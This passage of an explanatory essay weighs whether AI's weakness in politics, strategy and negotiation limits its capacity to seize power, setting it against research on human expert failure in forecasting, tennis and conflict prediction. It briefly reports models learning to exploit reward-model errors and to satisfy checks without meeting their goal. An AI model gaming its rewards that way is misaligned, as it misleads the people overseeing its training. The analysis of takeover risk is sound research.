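# Do human experts also fail where AI is said to be limited? Politics, strategy and negotiation as a test of the proposed bound on AI

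## What is the proposed bound on AI, and how does human failure count against it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced fastest in mathematics and computer programming, where a program can check a result in seconds. In politics, war and negotiation, a decision may take years to turn out well or badly, and other people respond to it in their own interests. Some writers conclude that AI will stay weak in such fields, and that this limits the harm it can do, because seizing power or winning a war takes skill in them. Together, these two claims are the proposed bound. One reply is that human experts also do badly at politics, strategy and negotiation, yet humans hold power and have caused catastrophes. How much this reply counts against the bound depends on what the bound claims and why people believe it.

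### Training on answers that a program can check

The AI systems are mostly language models, large neural networks that first learn to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Developers then improve the network by reinforcement learning. They let it attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the network's internal numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. What the network learns from this depends heavily on where the score comes from.

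One source is people. Developers collect human judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second network (a reward model) to predict those judgments, and let the reward model do the scoring. The other source is a program. For a problem $x$ with a known answer $a(x)$, the program reads the final answer out of the model's response $y$ and returns

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer in } y \text{ matches } a(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

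A score like this is a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open training recipes, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The Chinese company DeepSeek then used the method for its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added together two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the answer in the required format. It didn't use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen networks learn to exploit those models' errors.

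Mathematics and code suit this method because good checkers for them already exist. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists proof-checking software for mathematics, test suites for code, database lookup for factual questions and the final result for games. In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) says a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each.

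In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 problems in about three hours, on one machine with eight graphics processors. The model made roughly 61,000 scored attempts in that time, which is more practice than any diplomat gets at any task.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned the pattern into a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that help. People agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers have proposed, and that these were easy to verify. But Wei notes that a test without most of these properties would be unlikely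 to become popular, so we can infer little from solved benchmarks about tasks that have no benchmark.

The experiment by Yin and colleagues is better evidence, because it compares the two kinds of scoring directly. They kept the training algorithm and the number of problems fixed, and varied what the model practised on and what scored its answers. Practice on mathematics with a checker raised the model's score from 71.6% to 79.8% on a standard mathematics test, and from 58.5% to 82.9% on a coding test. On a test of open-ended conversation, judged by another AI, the mathematics practice raised its score from 4.3% to 29.9%, while practice on conversation with a reward model raised it to 61.2%. A different model, trained on 46 times as many checkable problems from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

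So a checker did not teach the qualities that it did not measure. Yet the model that practised conversation also scored 79.2% on the mathematics test, though its training never showed it a reference answer. Learning does not simply stop where checkers run out. What takes the checker's place is a prediction of human approval, and the conversation test measures something close to approval too. Advice on how to end a war could please the reward model and the judge and still be bad advice. (The models were also small, so the exact numbers may not carry over to the largest systems.)

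Developers are trying to fill the gap with written rubrics and AI judges that score separate aspects of an answer. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains that no single test captures success in open-ended tasks, because it is often ambiguous and has several dimensions. Even with a real checker, a model can learn to satisfy the check without reaching the goal behind it, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training. The guide rates this danger as low for mathematics and higher for tasks such as searching the web.

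### Unverifiable domains and adversarial domains

Politics and negotiation put two separate obstacles in the way of practice, and it helps to keep them apart.

An unverifiable domain is a field in which it is slow, costly or impossible to tell whether a decision was good. Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a whole population. No one is working against the dieter, so the only difficulty is the delay.

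An adversarial domain is a field in which other people respond to what you do and gain from your mistakes. Adversaries alone do not prevent a computer from being trained in a field. In poker, opponents watch how you bet and adjust, but the winner is clear as soon as the hand ends, which lets a computer practise. The poker program Pluribus learned to bet in a way that gave its human opponents no usable information about its cards.

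A ceasefire negotiation has both obstacles. Each side conceals what it would accept and may break the agreement if it would gain by doing so. Negotiators can learn whether the terms were good only by seeing whether the fighting resumes.

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026), of Harvard's Kennedy School, consider how anyone could test an AI system before a government relies on it. They give three reasons why success in foreign policy is so hard to check. First, foreign policy is hard to represent, because there is no fixed list of possible moves and negotiators can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Second, it is hard to infer what happened and why, because governments keep their preferences partly private and misrepresent them on purpose, and nobody can observe how events would have gone under a different decision. Third, success is hard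 to specify, because a government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own survival in office all at once, so defining a good outcome is partly a political act.

Diplomatic decisions are also hard to evaluate because their effects may unfold over months or years and can rarely be traced to one choice. Pozniak and Sania mention the durability of a ceasefire as one thing an evaluator could measure. This is reasonable, but durability takes a long time to assess, and a ceasefire can hold for reasons unrelated to its terms.

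Pozniak and Sania also looked for existing tests. Of the 79,954 records they screened, mostly by title and abstract, 12 evaluated AI at statecraft, five in real-world settings and seven in stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Governments may hold classified evaluations that such a search would miss. Pozniak and Sania recommend splitting the work into smaller tasks that people can score, such as flagging ambiguous clauses in a draft or tracking whether a party keeps an agreement. If that works, parts of foreign policy are more verifiable than the whole.

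### Reed's argument: no practice, no skill

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, the writer Tom Reed (2026) makes the most developed case based on what can't be verified. He argues against the belief that once AI can do AI research by itself, it will soon become better than humans at everything, perhaps inside a data centre that the rest of the world barely notices. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

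Reed starts from the claim that people and machines get good at most things only through practice. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. For many tasks, the internet holds plenty of commentary but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the task and how it turned out. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Code is the big exception, because the text is the work itself and programmers have made enormous amounts of it public. There is no such archive for "negotiating with Houthis", the armed movement in Yemen, and Reed says, half joking, that this "may save us all".

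Reed argues that even if future AI learned from data a hundred times more efficiently, this would not help with most tasks of interest, because the relevant data does not exist at all.

Another answer is that AI could simulate the practice. Reed objects that an AI that has never had access to the real skill cannot tell whether its simulated practice is helping. This problem arises even in coding. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular coding test. He also argues, more speculatively by his own account, that some information does not exist until people act. Customers and voters reveal what they want by choosing, and before they choose there is nothing for a simulator to copy.

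Reed doubts that, without a varied set of real problems for testing, researchers could perfect a method that lets an AI learn as it goes, the way a capable person does in a new country. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument. It rules out a general ability to learn because nobody could measure it in isolation, and he offers it more as scepticism than as proof. He also says that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

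Reed thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will come through deployment. AI companies will sell or use their systems across the economy, collect the results, and train on them. His version of the bound therefore limits how soon superintelligence can arrive and what AI can do in isolation from such data, and it loosens with every deployment that sends back useful data. He also allows for a shortcut, in which a company builds its own factories or firms to generate the data.

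### The argument from opponents who respond

In a footnote, Reed adds Herbie Bradley's worry that the tasks may change once AI starts doing them. That idea is central to the adversarial half of the bound.

Ankit Maloo (2026), in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, compares a language model to a friend in finance who reads your draft message to a busy designer and finds it polite. A co-worker who knows the designer sees that its "no rush" will send the request to the bottom of her pile. Maloo argues that developers train models on whether an answer looks good, and seldom on what the other side does after receiving it. A model told to negotiate aggressively will do so consistently, so an opponent can probe it, find the pattern and exploit it. He thinks smarter models alone will not fix this, and proposes training models among other self-interested agents that adapt, and scoring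 them on results.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument. They begin from the standard mathematical model of an agent learning to act. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, written $\pi$. In this model, $P$ and $R$ are fixed whatever policy the agent adopts.

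Among people, they are not. Trivedi and colleagues say that a learning problem has endogenous non-stationarity when putting a policy to use changes the way the world responds, or the reward, because other agents adapt to the policy. In symbols:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s,a) \neq P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{or} \quad R_\pi(s,a) \neq R(s,a)$$

The subscript marks what holds after the policy is in use. "Endogenous" means that the policy itself causes the change. A change of season also makes old data misleading, but it would have happened without the policy.

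Suppose a negotiating system learns from old records that when the other side threatens to walk out, holding firm ends the talks 70% of the time, so it learns to give way. Once opponents notice, they threaten to walk out whenever they want something, and most of the threats are now bluffs. Holding firm would now end the talks perhaps 20% of the time. The system's own behaviour has changed the probability, although the situation and the action look the same as in the records.

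Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting loss the train-test-deploy gap: performance on historical data minus performance in use. They go on to argue that more skill at exploiting old patterns can make performance in use worse. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable settings of the policy, $b_k$ for the policy with which another agent $k$ best responds to it, and $J$ for the first agent's expected total reward in use. Then

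$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \sum_{k} \frac{\partial J}{\partial b_k}\,\frac{db_k}{d\theta}$$

The first term on the right is the gain from improving the policy while everyone else stands still. The sum adds the effects of everyone else's best responses, which are negative if those responses hurt the agent. When the harmful responses are large enough, the total falls below zero even as the score on old data keeps rising. Trivedi and colleagues call this self-undermining. The result holds only where others adapt strongly and in ways that hurt the agent, and the algebra does not establish how strongly real diplomats or generals adapt.

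They argue that the AI could not be trained to predict the adaptations too, because no past data covers how people behave around a system that has never existed before. People may also change course because they know the system is predicting them, and the number of possible combinations of behaviour grows too fast to model. They also argue that open societies would not accept some steering of people as legitimate, even if the predictions were right.

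Trivedi and colleagues expect AI built on the assumption of a passive world to do damage by pushing markets and institutions into bad patterns that are hard to leave. They support the claim that such AI will perform worse than its tests suggest, but they do not conclude that this weakness will limit the harm it does.

### Weak compared with what?

The bound has two readings, depending on what AI's weakness is measured against. On the absolute reading, AI performs poorly: many of its forecasts are wrong, its plans fail, and its deals leave both sides worse off than they could have been. On the relative reading, AI performs worse than people do at the same tasks. Either can be true without the other, because the best experts may do as poorly as an AI, or may outperform one that does well.

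Reed's argument is mainly absolute. He expects the plans of an AI fresh from the data centre to fail in the real world, much as his own do in long board games. Maloo's is relative, since he compares models with experienced lawyers and negotiators. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defend a milder relative claim. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest, partly because they think people are already near the limit of what is possible. They do extend their argument to safety, saying that AI is much more tractable to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves. Their prediction is compatible with AI being as good as a trained human. A later response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, counts the predictions on forecasting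 and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will.

### The reply from human failure

Little in these arguments applies only to machines. A diplomat also waits years to learn whether a treaty was wise, and a general's enemy also adapts. The reply from human failure builds on that:

1. AI is weak in unverifiable and adversarial domains.
2. Human experts are weak in these domains too.
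3. Humans are nevertheless able to cause catastrophes.
4. So weakness in these domains does not make AI safe.

Someone can make this reply without believing that AI is weak, by assuming the bound's claim for the sake of argument and asking what follows. Showing that the claim is true would require tests in which AI systems forecast real events, plan against live opponents or bargain with people who want something different. These tests would have to be scored on results, not on graders' opinions of a strategy memo. The dozen papers that Pozniak and Sania found suggest that such evidence is thin for foreign policy.

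Showing that human experts are weak also requires scored records. A list of famous blunders proves little because it leaves out the decisions that went well. Better evidence would compare many expert judgments with a simple standard, such as chance, a rule of thumb or the best available result. It should also show how much the best experts differ from the average, since the people who win power may not be average.

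The reply depends on showing that people have caused catastrophes despite being bad at politics, strategy or negotiation, not just that people cause catastrophes, which is well known. A ruler who misjudges an enemy and stumbles into a ruinous war is a better example than one who outmanoeuvres every rival and then starves a province, because the second catastrophe may have depended on real skill. Historians would also have to separate the effects of skill from those of what the person already commanded, such as an army, an office or a loyal party.

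That matters because the conclusion rests on the unstated assumption that whatever lets people do great harm despite their weakness is also available to AI. If people did it by commanding an army, we need to know whether AI could get that command or serve someone who has it. If it happened because so many people were trying, the answer depends on how many AI systems will be trying, and what they will be trying to do.

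Human failure counts directly against the absolute reading of the bound. If people who perform poorly have caused catastrophes, then performing poorly does not by itself prevent them. Countering the relative reading also requires measuring the gap between people and AI. On a scale where perfect play scores 100 and human experts score 30, an AI that scores 25 and an AI that scores 3 are both worse than people and face the same weak opponents, but the human record is much better evidence of what the first could do. Maloo already grants in a footnote that humans are exploitable, but he answers that they learn from it over a career and language models do not. That is a claim about the gap, and testing it means giving people and AI the same tasks.

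## When does experience make people skilled, and when does it not?

Reed's rule that skill takes practice applies to people as much as to machines, but practice alone doesn't guarantee skill. Some professionals improve over a career, while others only grow more confident. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to find out what separates the two groups. Klein had spent years documenting experts whose intuitions were right, and Kahneman had spent years showing how intuitions go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they write that they expected to disagree but mostly didn't.

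### Regular cues and timely feedback

Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting crews. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, ran through it in their heads, and went ahead if it seemed likely to work. They could do this because they had seen so many fires. Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare just two plans, because they had little time. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but when interviewers took them through particular cases, they described cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

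Kahneman's formative experience was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew the candidates and could tell how well each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he knew. He called this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has learned. This can work only under two conditions. First, the environment must have "high validity", meaning that identifiable cues have stable relationships to later events or to the results of possible actions. There are usually signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but the public has no such signs of where a share price will go, because traders would already have acted on them. Second, people must have the chance to learn the cues through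 long practice with fast, clear feedback.

An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets win more often than bad ones, so players can learn from experience which bets are good.

Kahneman and Klein draw on an earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal. An intelligence analyst may become good at short-term judgments by getting plenty of feedback on them, then be just as confident about long-term judgments, where feedback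 is late, sparse and ambiguous. By the same reasoning, a diplomat could be very good at sensing when the other side is about to concede but have no skill in judging whether the treaty will last.

People also tend to do worse than simple formulas where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgment with mechanical prediction. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies and the expert in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In one study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and the researcher built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians did not apply their own rules consistently.

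So inconsistency, one source of human error, need not affect a machine. But a formula of this kind needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that stay much the same. Loan applications meet those requirements, but ceasefires mostly don't, for the reasons Pozniak and Sania gave about foreign policy in general.

### How people become confident without becoming accurate

The psychologist Robin Hogarth divided learning environments into kind ones, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and wicked ones, where it is missing or biased, according to Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a blog post on education. His example of someone in a kind environment is a meteorologist, who knows a lot about weather systems and soon sees whether a forecast was right.

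His most striking example of a wicked environment, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands in between. Many of the patients he suspected then fell ill, because he had infected them. He got clear feedback fairly quickly, but learned the wrong thing from it. A tally of his predictions would have made him look like an excellent diagnostician, and each new case would have made him more confident in his judgment.

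Governments can make the same mistake. Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour is secretly hostile and moves troops to the border. The neighbour arms in response, and the government takes this as proof that it was right. But the record doesn't show what the neighbour would have done if the government had not moved the troops.

People may also get feedback on some choices and not others. A recruiter sees how the people she hired perform, but rarely learns anything about those she rejected. Luck can also look like skill. If 1,000 commentators guess at random which way five evenly matched elections will go, about 31 will get all five right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill, and they call finance a rich source of examples.

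Those 31 commentators could not discover the truth from how sure they feel. Confidence depends largely on whether the information fits together, so several flimsy reports that repeat one another can make a person very confident. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgment is right, and that it is safer to ask how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it. They also note that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their mistakes, tend to refuse questions outside their competence.

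Overconfidence matters to the reply that human experts also fail, because it can lead people to act on their mistakes as well as make them less accurate. A ruler who misjudges an enemy may wait if unsure but attack if certain.

A later definition by Hogarth and two colleagues, quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), distinguishes the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it. An environment is kind when the two match closely and wicked when they don't. An opponent who changes tactics after you have studied him creates a mismatch, which raises the question of whether people can become skilled at all against opponents who adapt.

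### What good play against an opponent looks like

Tennis is a good test of whether having an opponent is enough to keep people from becoming skilled, because the server learns who won each point within seconds but faces a receiver who can exploit any pattern in the serve. If it is enough, professional servers and receivers should play badly by the standards of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do.

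In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders model each serve as two simultaneous choices. The server aims at the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans towards one side in anticipation. They give a made-up example that resembles their data. The entries are the server's chances of winning the point.

| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
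| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

Let $\theta$ be the share of points on which the receiver leans left. The server's chances of winning with a serve to the left and to the right are then

$$p_L(\theta) = 0.58\,\theta + 0.79\,(1-\theta), \qquad p_R(\theta) = 0.73\,\theta + 0.49\,(1-\theta).$$

If the receiver leans each way half the time, a serve to the left wins 68.5% of points and a serve to the right only 61%, so the server should always serve left. But a receiver who notices will always lean left, which cuts the win rate on left serves to 58% and makes serving right better. Neither player has a stable strategy until the receiver leans left exactly two-thirds of the time, when both serves win 65% and the server gains nothing by favouring one side. A similar calculation for the receiver shows that the server should serve left 8 times in 15, or about 53%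 of the time.

This pair of mixtures is a mixed-strategy equilibrium, meaning that each player chooses at random in fixed proportions and neither could do better by changing alone. It is also called minimax play when one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player makes their own worst possible result as good as it can be.

Two predictions follow. The server should win the same share of points when serving to either side, and the order of serves should be random. The order matters because a server who strictly alternated between left and right could have the right proportions, but any receiver would know where the next ball was going.

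The first prediction mainly tests the receiver, whose leaning makes the server's two options equally good, and the second tests the server.

### Do professionals play that way?

Walker and Wooders watched recordings of ten important men's tennis matches, played between 1974 and 1997, and noted the direction of 3,026 first serves and who won each point. They analysed each player's serves from each side of the court separately, which gave 40 cases. Win rates for left and right serves differed significantly at the usual 5% level in only one case, although chance alone would produce about two. Overall, servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right.

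The order of serves did not fit so well. Players switched sides too often, as people generally do when they try to behave randomly.

Novices were much further from equilibrium. Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to an experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a simple card game 105 times. The tests rejected equal win rates for 10 of the 50 players, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The order of the novices' choices also showed far more pattern than the order of the tennis players' choices.

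But a sample of ten matches can miss a lot. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver had leaned left half the time instead of two-thirds, their main test would have had only a 58% chance of detecting it. In 29 of the 40 cases, the two win rates were at least five percentage points apart, and there were too few serves in each case to tell how much of that gap was luck.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, removed most of that doubt for men. They used ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 professional matches, along with a more sensitive test. In simulations with roughly the number of serves that men hit, this test had an 85% chance of noticing receivers who leaned left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. It still gave no reason to reject equal win rates for men. (The test includes a random element, so they repeated it 10,000 times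 on the same data. For men's first serves, one run in 10,000 led to rejection at the 5% level.)

Women's results fitted less well, with about 45% of runs on first serves leading to rejection. The misfit came from matches where the receiver was in the lower-ranked half of the sample. When the receiver was in the upper half, servers did about equally well on both sides. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men's tennis eliminates more of the weak receivers, because men serve faster and win about twice as large a share of first serves outright. If so, what looks like learning is partly selection, because players who can't mix well don't stay at the top long enough to appear in the data.

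Both men and women still switched sides too often. Based on the estimates of Gauriot and colleagues, a man who serves to each side half the time and has just served right would serve right again about 42% of the time, and a woman about 34%, compared with 50% for a random server. This tendency was weaker among higher-ranked men than lower-ranked men, but rank made no clear difference among women.

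Results from team sports are less favorable to the professionals. *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (Kovash and Levitt, 2009) examined 3,110,429 pitches from Major League Baseball and 127,885 plays from the National Football League. Fastballs made up about 65% of the pitches, and batters did better against them than against slower or curving pitches, even when the pitcher, the batter and the count of balls and strikes were the same. So pitchers seem to throw too many fastballs. They were also about four percentage points less likely to throw a fastball if the previous pitch had been one.

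In American football, the attacking team chooses between running with the ball and passing it. A pass was worth roughly 0.07 points more than a run on average, so teams should have passed more often, or defences should have guarded more against passes. Teams were also almost 10 percentage points less likely to pass if they had just passed, and they were most likely to switch after a play went badly.

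These mistakes are real but fairly small. Kovash and Levitt roughly estimate that correcting them could win a baseball team up to two more games a year, and a football team a little over half a game in a 16-game season. They suggest that earlier studies missed such errors because their samples were small. That is a fair criticism of the study of ten tennis matches, but it doesn't explain why Gauriot and colleagues found so little wrong with men's win rates in a far larger sample. One possible reason for the difference is that football coaches can hardly see an advantage of 0.07 points per play when the results of single plays vary so much more than that, so they get immediate feedback but learn very little from it about whether a choice was right.

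Even the evidence from men's tennis is in dispute. *Minimax Under Pressure* (Depoorter, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015 and separated ordinary points from high-pressure ones, such as those where the server could lose the game. It also counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third option. For the ten players together, it rejected equilibrium play with 99% confidence, and eight of the ten tended to save their better serves for the most important points. When points were not separated by pressure, most of the evidence against equilibrium disappeared.

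A receiver who knows this can prepare for it. In the 1980 Wimbledon final, John McEnroe sent about half of his serves from one side of the court to Björn Borg's forehand, which looks like good mixing. But when he was one point from losing a game, he served to the forehand only about 20% of the time, and Borg eventually began moving across before the serve. Depoorter and colleagues accept that saving a serve may be sensible, since receivers get used to what they see often. If so, the players are departing from a simplified model of tennis but may still be playing well.

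On balance, people can become highly skilled even against opponents who adapt. Top professionals come close to equilibrium on the choices they make thousands of times, and the patterns that remain do them little harm in their usual competition. But the skill may be narrow. Gauriot and colleagues report that one team found professional footballers also mixed their choices well in abstract laboratory games, but another team could not replicate the result. Expert chess players did no better than typical students in a laboratory game that calls for reasoning backwards from the end, which they might be expected to do well.

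### Two separate obstacles

Tennis is adversarial, but it is easy to verify who won. The table below sorts tennis and four other activities by how soon people learn whether they did well and by whether someone is adapting to beat them.

| | No adaptive opponent | Adaptive opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast feedback** | Weather forecasting | Tennis, poker |
| **Slow feedback** | Long-range political forecasting | War |

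Some of the placements are rough. Poker players see quickly who won a hand but need many hands to learn whether they bet well. Weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. Politicians respond to one another but seldom act to make a forecaster wrong, so a political forecaster has no opponent in the way a tennis player does. A government can wait years to learn whether a war was worth fighting, but a patrol leader may know within minutes whether an ambush worked.

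The table also leaves out Kahneman and Klein's first condition, that there must be regular cues to learn. They say long-range political forecasting has almost none. If so, faster feedback would not help much. They class warfare with poker as an uncertain activity in which the best moves still reliably improve the chance of success. If they are right, a general's main difficulty is getting enough practice, since few generals command in more than a handful of wars, while a poker player can play thousands of hands in a year.

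The two obstacles are separate, so evidence about one does not settle the other. The tennis studies show that people can cope with adaptive opponents when results come quickly, but not how well they do when results take years. Poor long-range political forecasts are no evidence that opponents defeat human skill, since the forecasters had no opponents. Likewise, Pluribus's success at poker is little evidence of how well a program would do in war. We also cannot estimate how hard war is by adding the two difficulties together, because when results are slow, an enemy can adapt and make a lesson out of date before anyone has learned it.

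## How well do human experts predict politics, and how does AI compare?

Forecasting is the part of politics where skill is easiest to measure, because anyone can check whether a government fell before a given date, while people may argue for decades about whether a sanctions policy was wise. Researchers have collected political experts' forecasts since the 1980s, and more recently they have asked AI systems the same kind of question.

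### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning:

- If the candidate wins, the score is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$.
- If the candidate loses, the score is $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$.

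Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles these figures for yes-or-no questions.)

If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, her score will on average be

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right vanishes only when $q=p$, so she does best by stating what she believes. The second term doesn't depend on her skill, and it is largest for events that are as likely to happen as not. A perfect forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25, while a sloppy one who gives a 10% chance to events that happen 5% of the time scores 0.05. So a Brier score means little until you know how hard the questions were, and several disputes about human and AI forecasters depend on that difficulty.

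Researchers also assess calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

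### Political experts against simple rules

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war contradicted one another. For almost 20 years, he then asked experts for predictions he could check, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005.

Tetlock's 284 experts, who included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts, made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, puts the number of predictions at 82,361, while Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* give roughly 28,000. Both figures can be right if the larger one counts every probability separately, because the basic question had three possible answers.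 For example, an expert might have to say how likely a government was to lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election.

*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Collins, reports that the typical expert had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience but barely did better than giving each of the three possible answers an equal chance. Predicting that the recent past would continue worked better than asking an expert, and statistical models did much better still. Neither years of experience nor specializing in the subject of the question made a difference to accuracy, though specialists were more confident. The review also reports that about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened.

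The experts did easily beat Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts were dreadful. The economist Bryan Caplan has used this in the experts' defence. He argues that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, which made random guessing look better. Experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent in a year. Collins accepts this but thinks the fair comparison is with simple extrapolation, which beat the experts. He also notes that the experts were filling in a survey with nothing at stake, so they probably gave many answers with little thought.

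Better experts differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called people who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who piece together many small and conflicting considerations "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Yet the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes went in different directions and cancelled out.

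Tetlock also found that the media value qualities associated with bad forecasting, such as single-minded determination. If political parties promote people for the same qualities, those who win power may predict worse than the average expert. But Tetlock studied commentators and advisers, and top government leaders may differ from them.

### Predicting what the parties to a conflict will do

Many of Tetlock's questions concerned elections and economies, where thousands or millions of people decide the result. A negotiator or general more often needs to know what a particular opponent will do next. Green and Armstrong tested whether experts can predict this in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004; final version published 2007).

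They wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, which were either obscure or disguised so that nobody would recognise them. Each description listed three to six decisions that the parties might have reached. They emailed the descriptions to specialists in the relevant field, conflict management or forecasting, who returned 106 forecasts. University students, who were paid to take part, read the same material and made 169 forecasts.

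| Conflict | Guessing | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand public money | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Manufacturer proposes a new arrangement to retailers | 33% | 5% | 38% |
| Hostile takeover bid | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Football players want a larger share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 18% |
| Controversial investment proposal | 33% | 29% | 36% |
| Employee resists the downgrading of her job | 25% | 44% | 31% |
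| Nations prepare for war over water | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| Nurses strike for equal pay | 33% | 68% | 73% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **29%** | **32%** |

The experts' four-point advantage over guessing could easily have come from chance. The 77 people Green and Armstrong had asked, mostly academics and practitioners at their talks, expected the experts to be right 45% of the time and the students 30%. Experience didn't help. Experts with less than five years in conflict management were right 36% of the time and those with more were right 29% of the time, though with about 50 forecasts in each group, that gap could also be chance. The published version, *The Ombudsman*, reports that the experts were nonetheless confident.

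The experiment covered only eight conflicts, and only one was between nations. On that one, four of eight experts and five of eleven students chose correctly, but these groups are too small to support any conclusion about diplomats. A specialist on a region may also know how a particular minister behaves when cornered, but couldn't use that knowledge because the descriptions disguised who was involved. The experiment therefore tested whether general expertise in conflict improves prediction, and there was almost no sign that it does.

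Green and Armstrong suspect that conflicts are too complicated to think through unaided, because the parties react to one another many times and change as they do so. They first tried asking students how often each decision would occur in 100 similar situations, but 33% of forecasts were right with or without this question. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that accuracy rose from 32% to 46% when experts were asked to list similar past conflicts and rate how closely each one matched. Green also had people play the parties and argue until they reached a decision. Green and Armstrong cite this companion work as evidence that substantially better forecasts are possible. Role-players need not know more than an expert does, because they can make a threat and see the reaction, which an expert has to imagine.

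### People who forecast well

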